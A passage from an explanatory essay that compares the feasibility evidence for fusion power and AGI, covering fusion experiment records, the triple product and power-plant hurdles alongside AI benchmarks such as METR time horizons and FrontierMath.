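where p_th is the threshold and d, the code distance, is the smallest number of faults that can corrupt the information unnoticed. Each time engineers increase d by two, they multiply the error rate by p/p_th.

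Google's quantum team tested this in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). Each increase of two in the code distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, which suggests that the physical error rate was a little under half the threshold. Their largest memory used 101 qubits at distance 7 and had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per cycle. If the same factor held at larger distances, reaching one error per million cycles would take a distance of 27 and about 1,450 physical qubits per protected qubit. In *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025), researchers using single atoms as qubits measured the same factor between distances 3 and 5. Errors also fell with distance on an IBM processor in *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026), at least in the patches of the chip the researchers selected.

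The guarantee depends on assumptions about the errors, which *Scaling and renormalization in fault-tolerant quantum computers* makes explicit. Roughly, faults in different places must be mostly independent. Google's team ran a simpler code up to distance 29 and found that bursts of correlated errors, about one an hour, limited its performance. The theorem does not cover large enough bursts, so engineers have to find their causes and remove them.

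Lawson's condition describes what a plasma must do. The threshold theorem comes with a method for building a reliable machine from unreliable parts, and a laboratory can test that method on a small device before anyone pays for a large one. The theorem is therefore much better evidence of feasibility than Lawson's condition, although it does not show that a machine with millions of good qubits would be affordable.

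### A dispute that theory could not settle

In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in the right place. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that such machines could never work. He reasoned that a chemical reaction involves many atoms in a very small space, so the "fingers" needed to control them all would be too fat to fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers.

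Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. The designs would position whole molecules and leave the rest to ordinary chemistry, much as ribosomes do when they build proteins. In their 2003 debate in Chemical & Engineering News, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his assemblers would work without water or enzymes. Smalley thought pushing molecules together mechanically would seldom produce the intended reaction.

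The US Congress asked the National Research Council to study whether manufacturing of this general kind was feasible. In its 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, the council's committee accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the systems could carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors would occur. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

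Drexler had done far more arithmetic than Lawson, but his results depended on parts nobody had made and reactions nobody had measured. Smalley's objections had a similar weakness, because they applied to one conception of an assembler and he did not derive them from a law that every possible assembler must obey. More calculation of the same kind would not have ended the argument, so the committee was right to ask for experiments.

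### The Sun and the brain as existence proofs

Drexler's ribosome is an existence proof, a working example which shows that something is physically possible. The best-known one for fusion is the Sun. It proves that nuclei can fuse and release energy for billions of years, but its method can't be used on Earth because it confines its fuel with the gravity of a mass 330,000 times Earth's. The Sun also produces little power for its size. Its core generates less than 300 watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap, while the Atomic Energy Commission's planners envisaged a reactor generating a few million. The hydrogen bomb shows that people can set off fusion themselves, but not that they can control it as a source of power.

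The human brain is the existence proof for AGI. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and does every kind of cognitive work people do. If thinking is a physical process, some arrangement of matter can produce general intelligence. Someone who believes the mind is not physical will reject that premise, but most scientists accept it.

The brain is in one way a better precedent than the Sun, because it already works at a convenient size and on very little power. But it still doesn't prove that a digital computer can do the same work, that people can find out how to program or train one, or that they could afford to. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours. The brain also isn't evidence that anything can be much more intelligent than a person.

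### Are minds too complex to engineer?

Some writers think they can show that AGI is impossible despite the example of the brain. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system. Its behaviour depends on more than its last few states, and averages do not capture it.
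2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. Therefore nobody can engineer AGI.

Rapaport finds the fourth step ambiguous because it could mean either that mathematicians do not know how to model complex systems in this way or that no method could ever exist. The conclusion needs the second claim, but Landgrebe and Smith mostly give evidence for the first. They cite Turing's halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but they do not derive a contradiction as Turing did. To rule out new mathematics, they appeal to the opinions of eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

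The second step is weaker still. An emulation copies how a system works inside, while a simulation only has to produce similar results. AGI needs only a simulation that performs within the human range. People act on inexact predictions all the time, but Landgrebe and Smith say such predictions are not enough for a machine acting in the real world. They want self-driving cars, for example, to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that a car is good enough if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. Engineers also build steam engines without being able to model every detail of how they work.

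Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. But by 2023 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did so, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, and their developers did not need a model of the brain. A narrower version of Landgrebe and Smith's claim is still true: nobody can prove in advance how such a system will behave in every situation it may meet. That matters to a regulator who wants a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't make AGI impossible.

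### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but they challenge the way companies build AI, which is to train it on data.

They imagine an engineer who can sample examples of situations and of how people behave in them. She must find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, at least slightly more often than chance. They prove that if she had a fast method for doing this, computer scientists could use it to quickly solve every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a delivery route shorter than a given length. Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method for all of NP exists. If they are right, the engineer has no fast method either, and the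 computing resources she needs grow explosively as the situations become more complicated.

The same year, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. In effect, it requires the engineer's method to work for any pattern that could link situations to behaviour, including patterns that are very hard to learn from examples, just as nobody could learn the combination of one safe by watching people open others. A method for building AGI only has to work for the patterns in human behaviour, which may be much easier to learn. Children, for example, learn grammar from the people around them because grammar is regular.

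Guerzhoy also explained why the proof would be hard to repair. A repair would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like". It would also have to account for each learning system's built-in bias towards some patterns over others, which may happen to suit the task.

His objection seems decisive against the claim about AGI, although the theorem may be sound for arbitrary data. Language models already match human behaviour far more often than chance. This does not strictly refute van Rooij and colleagues, whose result is about how the computation required grows as situations become more complicated. But to apply the result to AGI, they would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

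### Does AI have a threshold derived from theory?

AGI developers have no number like Lawson's to aim for. Lawson could use quantities that physicists knew how to measure and a law that connected them to the goal. AI researchers can measure computing power, data and test scores, but they have no law relating these to general intelligence. Scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its errors, are patterns that researchers found in experiments, and they don't give the error rate at which a model becomes an AGI.

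A theorem from 1989 shows that a large enough neural network can imitate any continuous mathematical function as closely as anyone likes. But it does not show how large the network must be for a given task, or whether training would find the right settings.

Other researchers have based their estimates on the brain. In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He considered figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Single AI chips have reached 10¹⁵ since about 2022, at the low precision that AI programs use, so hardware of this speed is now easy to buy. The difficult part is writing the right software, which Carlsmith's estimate doesn't explain how to do, much as Lawson's criterion didn't explain how to achieve the necessary τ.

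The closest thing to an ignition condition in AI comes from economics and concerns how fast AI improves once machines do the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discussed it in 2025. The condition depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed, more efficient software does more research, which makes the software more efficient again. If r is above 1, each doubling in efficiency comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, good ideas become harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, and progress slows.

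This is a real threshold, but a funder can't use it the way Lawson's colleagues used theirs. It applies only after AI can do the research, so it doesn't show whether anyone can build such an AI, or how. Physicists can measure ⟨σv⟩ with an accelerator, but economists have to estimate r from patchy records of past software progress, and plausible estimates fall on both sides of 1.

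## Measured progress: seventy years of fusion experiments

Once fusion researchers had Lawson's target, they could measure how far short of it each machine fell. But the reliability of these measurements depended on the methods used, as British physicists found out in 1958.

### ZETA's neutrons

In January 1958, physicists at Harwell in England announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved controlled fusion. ZETA was a toroidal pinch, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which a large electric current heats the gas and creates the magnetic field that squeezes it. When the team filled it with deuterium, they detected up to about a million neutrons per pulse. Deuterium nuclei often release neutrons when they fuse, and Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas.

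The neutrons came from fusion, but not the kind that could run a reactor. In a hot gas the nuclei move in all directions, so the neutrons should have the same average energy whichever way they leave. Basil Rose and his colleagues at Harwell found that neutrons travelling with the current had more energy than those travelling against it. Instabilities in the plasma had created electric fields that drove a few nuclei into the others, as a small particle accelerator would. Producing fusion this way takes far more energy than it releases. Harwell withdrew the claim in May, less than four months after making it.

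Wurzel and Hsu, who tabulate the best results from each type of machine, list ZETA's fuel temperature as 0.09 keV, or about 1 million degrees. Its triple product was 9 × 10¹⁴ keV·s/m³, about three million times too low for ignition.

Companies still announce neutron counts. *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the Californian company Fuse produced 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in a single shot. Even if every neutron came from a deuterium–tritium reaction, the shot released less than 4 joules of fusion energy, not quite enough to warm a gram of water by one degree Celsius.

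### A British laser in Moscow

In 1968 the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich reported that T-3, a tokamak in Moscow, had heated its electrons to about 1 keV and held their energy for several milliseconds. Like ZETA, T-3 passed a current through a ring of plasma, but it added a much stronger magnetic field running the long way round the ring, which kept the plasma steadier. Many Western physicists doubted the result because the Soviet team had worked out the temperature from the plasma's total pressure, and a small number of very fast electrons could have given the same reading.

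Artsimovich invited a team from Culham, Britain's fusion laboratory, to check. In 1969 they took a laser and several tonnes of equipment to Moscow and shone the laser through the plasma. Electrons slightly change the colour of the light they scatter, and faster electrons change it more, so the spread of colours shows how fast the electrons are moving. A few fast electrons could not make the plasma seem hotter than it was, because most of the scattered light comes from the others. The team measured an electron temperature of about 1 keV, as Artsimovich had said.

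The evidence was much better than ZETA's because a rival group had obtained it with a method that avoided the suspected error. Princeton soon rebuilt its main fusion machine as a tokamak, and in Wurzel and Hsu's tables the machine's triple product rises from 10¹⁴ in 1969 to 6.8 × 10¹⁶ in 1971. However, T-3's nuclei, the particles that fuse, had reached only 0.3 keV.

A funder looking at fusion in 1975 would have seen rapid progress. The French tokamak TFR had reached a triple product of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ the year before, 65 times T-3's figure. That was a good reason to pay for a larger tokamak, which would show whether the plasma stayed under control as it got hotter. But it was too early to plan power stations, because the best triple product was still more than 2,000 times too low, the fuel was less than a tenth as hot as it needed to be, and no tokamak had yet run on deuterium and tritium.

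### The records of the 1990s

The larger tokamaks did work. These are some of the steps in Wurzel and Hsu's tables, with their projections for two machines that have not yet run:

| Machine | Year | Temperature of nuclei (keV) | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA (Britain) | 1957 | 0.09 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| T-3 (Soviet Union) | 1969 | 0.3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| TFR (France) | 1974 | 0.95 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
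| Alcator C (US) | 1984 | 1.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| JET (Europe) | 1991 | 18.6 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR (US) | 1995 | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| SPARC (US) | 2027, projected | 20 | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| ITER (international) | 2039, projected | 20 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Between T-3 and TFTR, the record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 20 months on average. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled slightly more slowly, about every two years.

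Part of the rise came from a lucky discovery. Physicists had found that the harder they heated a tokamak plasma, the faster it lost its energy. Then in 1982 a German team noticed that above a certain heating power, the plasma suddenly became less turbulent and held its energy about twice as well. No theory had predicted this "high-confinement mode". According to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026), a model that reliably predicts the heating power needed to reach this mode appeared only in 2026. Until then, designers relied on patterns observed in earlier machines.

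Most tokamaks run on pure deuterium, because tritium is scarce and radioactive, so their triple products show how well they would perform with a deuterium-tritium mixture. JET, the Joint European Torus in England, and TFTR, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, used that mixture. In November 1991 JET produced 1.7 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 14 MW of heating, a scientific gain of 0.12. TFTR reached 0.28 in May 1994. On 31 October 1997 JET produced about 16 MW from about 26 MW of heating, a gain of 0.63, and no tokamak has exceeded that gain since.

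### Why the records stopped

A funder who extended the trend in 1998 would have expected ignition that same year, because TFTR's record was about a quarter of the triple product needed, or two doublings short. But the trend came from machines that had already been built, and nobody was building the next one. A larger plasma generally holds its energy longer because the heat has further to travel to escape. The next step was therefore ITER, a tokamak with about ten times JET's plasma volume, which needed an international agreement and many billions of dollars. TFTR had closed in 1997, and the United States left the ITER project soon after, returning in 2003.

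A funder in 1998 could rightly have concluded that a tokamak can get close to breakeven and that a larger one would probably pass it. The measurements gave no grounds for predicting when that would happen. They also gave no grounds for calling fusion a failure when results stopped improving, since nobody had the equipment to break the record.

JET's last campaigns made progress without a record gain. The team used deuterium and tritium again in 2021 and 2023, mainly to practise holding the kind of plasma ITER will need. One shot in 2021 released 59 megajoules (MJ) at a gain of 0.33, and one in 2023 released 69 MJ at a gain of 0.37. No other fusion experiment had released as much energy, though the gains were well below the 1997 figure. JET had kept the reaction going for about five seconds instead of peaking briefly. Even so, a power station making 2.5 gigawatts (GW) of heat would produce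 69 MJ in about 0.03 seconds.

ITER is being built in southern France. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that workers installed the seventh of its core's nine sections in late November 2026, and that the last two should follow by mid-2027. The project has been delayed several times and now plans fusion with deuterium alone in 2035. Wurzel and Hsu expect full performance with tritium in 2039.

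SPARC, a much smaller tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, may get there first. Its magnets use new superconductors to produce a stronger field, which can hold a denser plasma. By Wurzel and Hsu's figures, SPARC's fuel should be four times as dense as ITER's but keep its energy for 0.77 seconds, compared with 3.7 for ITER, so their triple products should be similar. In the company's August account, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) says that SPARC will start operating "in coming months". It will begin with simple low-power plasmas and work up to a gain above 1. The company designed it for a gain above 10 and has tested 13 of its main magnets, but magnet tests cannot show how the plasma will behave.

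### The laser that crossed the threshold

Laser fusion had a slower start. John Nuckolls, who proposed the idea at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California in the 1960s, predicted that it would take about 1,000 joules of laser light. Kim Budil, the laboratory's current director, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that it took two million. Nuckolls had worked with a pencil and a computer model that treated the pellet as perfectly round and followed events only along a single line from its surface to its centre. The model therefore left out the flaws in real pellets and the uneven way lasers squeeze them.

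The National Ignition Facility spent its first decade finding and fixing such problems. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presentation gives the best energy from each campaign, starting with 2.5 kilojoules (kJ) in the first. A more stable way of crushing the pellet raised that to 25 kJ, and a diamond shell around the fuel and a more even squeeze raised it to 55 kJ. Then progress seemed to stop. In Wurzel and Hsu's tables, the best shots of August 2017, October 2019 and November 2019 released 53, 53 and 56 kJ, about 3 per cent of the laser energy. The energy figures did not show improvements in the simulations, though. The laboratory reports that its simulations matched the experiments much better once they covered many kinds of flaw in three dimensions, including rough capsule surfaces and an uneven squeeze.

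In February 2021 a laser shot released 170 kJ, and on 8 August another released 1.3 MJ, which the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) reported was 25 times its 2018 record. This did not require a laser 25 times better. Fusion heats the fuel, and hotter fuel fuses faster, so near ignition a small improvement in the squeeze can greatly increase the energy released. Anyone judging the laboratory by its energy output in 2019 would have badly underestimated how close it was to ignition. Tokamak progress had stalled because nobody had built the next machine, whereas the laser team was still improving its machine in ways the results did not yet show.

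At the end of 2021, a funder could rightly have concluded that fusion fuel can heat itself in a laboratory and that a gain above 1 was probably near. But one success did not show that the team could repeat it, and in September 2022 a shot with slightly more laser energy released only 1.2 MJ. The earlier success also did not bring a power station close, since the 1.3 MJ it released was less than half of one per cent of the energy the facility had used.

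The gain passed 1 in December 2022, when the facility released 3.1 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser light. Seven more shots had gains above 1 by April 2025, which were, in order, 1.9, 1.3, 1.5, 2.4, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.13. The last two used the same improved target design and almost the same laser energy, but the first released 5 MJ and the second 8.6 MJ. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. A power station would need every target to be as well made as the one in the second shot.

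*NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) reports that the 8.6 MJ shot of 7 April 2025 was still the record when the facility's users met in February 2026. By then, debris had damaged the optics that aim the beams, and the laboratory had temporarily lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) gives a plan to replace the worst parts and then raise the laser's maximum energy to 2.6 MJ by 2032, which could release more than 30 MJ per shot. The NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, approved the increase in April 2026. Its purpose is to help maintain those weapons, not to develop fusion power.

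### When the triple product misleads

The triple product is a sound measure, but it can still mislead an investor who looks at nothing else. To see why, compare the fusion energy a plasma releases during one confinement time, τ, with the heat it holds. With E for the energy of one reaction and the other symbols as in Lawson's condition, the ratio is:

(n²⟨σv⟩E/4) × τ ÷ 3nT = nTτ × (E/12) × (⟨σv⟩/T²)

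The first factor, nTτ, is the triple product, and E/12 is a constant. Two plasmas with the same triple product therefore do equally well only if ⟨σv⟩/T² is also the same. This quantity hardly changes between 10 and 20 keV. At 2.6 keV it is about a seventh of its value at 20 keV, and at 43 keV it is less than half.

Investors have to read a triple product together with the temperature behind it. Wurzel and Hsu give the example of MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico that crushes a metal cylinder of magnetised fuel. In 2018 it reached a triple product of 1.1 × 10²¹, which puts it on the breakeven line on their chart of magnetic-fusion records. But that line is drawn for fuel at about 20 keV, and MagLIF's was at 2.6 keV. MagLIF also used pure deuterium, which fuses much less readily than a deuterium–tritium mixture. Even with that mixture, it would have released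 only about a seventh as much energy per unit of heat in the fuel as a 20 keV plasma with the same triple product.

Fuel can also be too hot. TFTR's record triple product of 1995 came from nuclei at 43 keV, and that shot had a gain of only 0.16. JET's best shot of 1997 had a lower triple product but almost four times the gain. Temperature explains only part of this difference. The triple product also uses values from the hot centre of the plasma and leaves out the fuel mix, so it can overstate the performance of a machine whose plasma is poor elsewhere or short of tritium.

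After ignition, the triple product is no longer a reliable measure of progress in laser fusion. In August 2017 the National Ignition Facility reached a triple product of 1.7 × 10²² and released 53 kJ. A shot in August 2021 had a slightly lower triple product, 1.6 × 10²², but released 25 times as much energy. Fuel that ignites blows itself apart sooner, which shortened the confinement time from 154 trillionths of a second in 2017 to 89 trillionths in 2021. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop tracking the facility's triple product after ignition and use the gain instead.

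The triple product can rise even when an experiment fails to do the one thing it was meant to do. General Fusion, a Canadian company, wants to heat plasma by squeezing it inside a collapsing metal wall. In its best early test, which used explosives, the density of electrons rose almost 200-fold, but the nuclei warmed only from 600 to 629 electronvolts. Squeezing a gas heats it only if the heat cannot escape first, and the electrons lost their energy in about 50 millionths of a second, while the squeeze took 139. Yet Wurzel and Hsu calculate that partway through the squeeze, just as the plasma started to become unstable, the triple product was already six times its starting value. Almost all of that increase came from density and confinement time.

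MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that in October 2026 General Fusion announced a plasma temperature above 1 keV. This is a real advance, because the temperature had previously failed to rise, but it is still less than a tenth of the temperature at which ignition is easiest.

### What a power station needs besides gain

A perfect triple product would still leave out most of what makes a power station. It does not include the electricity the machine uses. Hurricane (2024), a physicist at Livermore, lists how much energy survives each stage on its way to the fuel at the National Ignition Facility, and each stage gives a different "gain". Applied to the shot of December 2022, which released about 3.1 MJ, his typical figures give roughly these results:

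| Energy counted as input | Amount (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in the facility's capacitors | 300–400 | 0.01 |
| Laser light reaching the target | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| X-rays absorbed by the fuel capsule | 0.15–0.25 | 12–21 |
| Energy reaching the fuel itself | 0.01–0.02 | 155–310 |

A company could quote any of the last three figures and truthfully claim to have passed breakeven. The April 2025 record raised the first figure only to between 0.02 and 0.03. Pacific Fusion, a Californian company, is aiming to pass that harder test. World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion breaks ground on New Mexico facility* (2026) describes a machine meant to release more fusion energy by 2030 than it initially stores, which the company says nobody has done. Even that would not cover the losses in turning heat back into electricity.

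ITER has a similar gap. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), it should produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a gain of 10, but may draw another 300 MW of electricity to run. Converting 40 per cent of the 500 MW into electricity would yield 200 MW, less than that 300 MW. ITER is a research device and will not generate electricity, so this shortfall is not a flaw, but even if it succeeds, a working power plant will still be a large step away.

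A laser fusion plant would also have to fire shots far more often than today's experiments do. The National Ignition Facility took 28 months to fire its first eight shots with a gain above 1. A plant delivering 1 GW of electricity at the same 40 per cent efficiency needs 2.5 GW of heat, which would take about 290 shots a second at 8.6 MJ each. Designers would prefer bigger shots. At 250 MJ each, about 29 times the present record, ten a second would be enough, but the plant would still use 864,000 targets a day. Each shot would make about 28 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth $1.40 at five cents a kilowatt-hour, and the laser would use some of it. Each target, which laboratories now make with great care, would therefore have to cost much less than $1.40.

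Tritium supply is another problem. Deuterium, the other fuel, is plentiful in seawater, but tritium is very scarce in nature, and half of any stock decays in about 12 years. A plant making 2.5 GW of heat would burn about 140 kilograms of tritium a year. The world's civilian stock is probably around 25 to 30 kilograms, most of it a by-product of Canadian nuclear reactors. Fusion plants would have to make their own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which can turn into tritium when a neutron hits it. The margin is narrow because each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons always escape or hit something else. Designers plan to add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when one strikes them, but no fusion machine has yet bred the tritium it burned.

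The same neutrons damage the reactor. They knock atoms in the steel out of place and leave helium inside it, which makes the metal swell and turn brittle. In the inner wall of a power station, each atom might be displaced ten times or more in a year of full operation. In ITER's wall, each atom should be displaced only a few times in the reactor's whole life, so ITER cannot test how long a power station's wall would last. If operators had to replace the wall every couple of years, using robots because the old one was radioactive, the plant might stand idle for months at a time while its owners kept paying interest on its construction loans.

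Governments have begun planning direct tests of these problems. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the European Commission proposed two pilot facilities, one for magnetic fusion and one for laser-style fusion, to reduce the risks of building the first power stations. An investor can ask a fusion company for similar evidence, such as how much tritium a test blanket has produced, how many shots its laser has fired without repair, or how long a sample of its wall has survived under neutrons of the right energy.

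## Measured progress: tests and results in AI

Fusion physicists can measure how far a machine is from breakeven by dividing the energy it releases by the energy put in. AI researchers have no such ratio, so they compare AI systems with people on tests and look at what the systems have achieved outside tests, such as proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

### Time horizons

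The best-known measurement of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it because test scores alone did not show what a system could do in practice. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks its work. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it would succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person.

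METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the mathematics. If a task takes people a time t and the agent's horizon is h, the probability p that the agent completes the task follows

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × log₂(h/t)

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. Suppose, for illustration, that h is two hours and β is 0.7. The agent would complete about 80 per cent of half-hour tasks but only 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

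OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) had a task-completion time horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 (2025) reached 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

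The latest values are also the least certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have been barely better than its predecessor, which scored about five hours, or able to do more than a week's work. METR had too few long tasks to narrow the range. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 long ones, and experts estimated the rest. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart and warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

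These problems affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

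A steady doubling of the horizon also does not mean steady growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine.

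### From test tasks to ordinary work

Unlike most office work, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear standard of success. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the project would often be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace a day of that person's work. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

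Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. Extrapolating from the chart, Naam estimated that the best systems of September 2026 should complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. By his calculation, the companies' figures imply a task length of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

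The true gap is probably smaller. Naam got 26.7 hours by converting scores on another index into METR's units, at lengths where METR considers its own chart unreliable. Using the estimated horizon of each company's own model, instead of that of the best model in the field, reduced the ratios from 133 and 177 to 33 and 41. Employees may also give agents impossible jobs, whereas people had completed most of METR's tasks. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job a company could hand to an AI.

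Part of the gap comes from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. This works best where a computer can score the results, as in programming and mathematics. Nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction, because its value may take years to appear. Tests that a program can score are therefore likely to come from the areas where AI improves fastest.

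METR has begun to add harder and messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. To test whether a system can do a month of work, an evaluator has to find people willing to spend a month on the same work, and a newer system may be out by the time they finish.

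### A mathematics test that ran out

Epoch AI, a research organisation, designed FrontierMath as a mathematics test that would last. The problems in its hardest section, Tier 4, are research-level, but each has a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system scored about 5 per cent. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning the best scores are now too high for it to measure further progress.

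OpenAI paid for the test and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, so its models might have seen the questions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the problems that Epoch had kept back and only 25 per cent of those OpenAI could see. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant. Mistakes in the test were a bigger problem. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 12 problems in June 2026 and removed 7 more, about two-fifths of the set in total, so earlier scores were partly affected by these errors. Astra's 97.6 per cent matches 40 right answers out of the 41 problems that would remain.

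Like Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 is now saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent on the test, which comes from Chollet's organisation and puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. This result is harder to dismiss as memorised knowledge than a high score in mathematics would be. But a saturated test can show only that a system has passed a certain level, not by how much.

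Epoch has already made a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 unsolved problems from a collection associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each one on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. The same model therefore scores near the top of one mathematics test and near the bottom of another, and neither percentage measures how far AI has come in mathematics.

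### Choosing experiments

Much of the argument that AI could transform society quickly depends on whether it can do AI research. Researchers need to choose experiments worth running as well as write code. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to choose experiments on eight open-ended research problems. The AI system being tested designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, kept the same across all tests, ran the experiments. The system could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

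Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and took the best attempt as the standard. A researcher who matches that score with half the computing has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 AI models, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours of chip time where the best expert needed 40. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead may be slight. There were also only three experts per problem on average, and another very good expert could have raised the standard.

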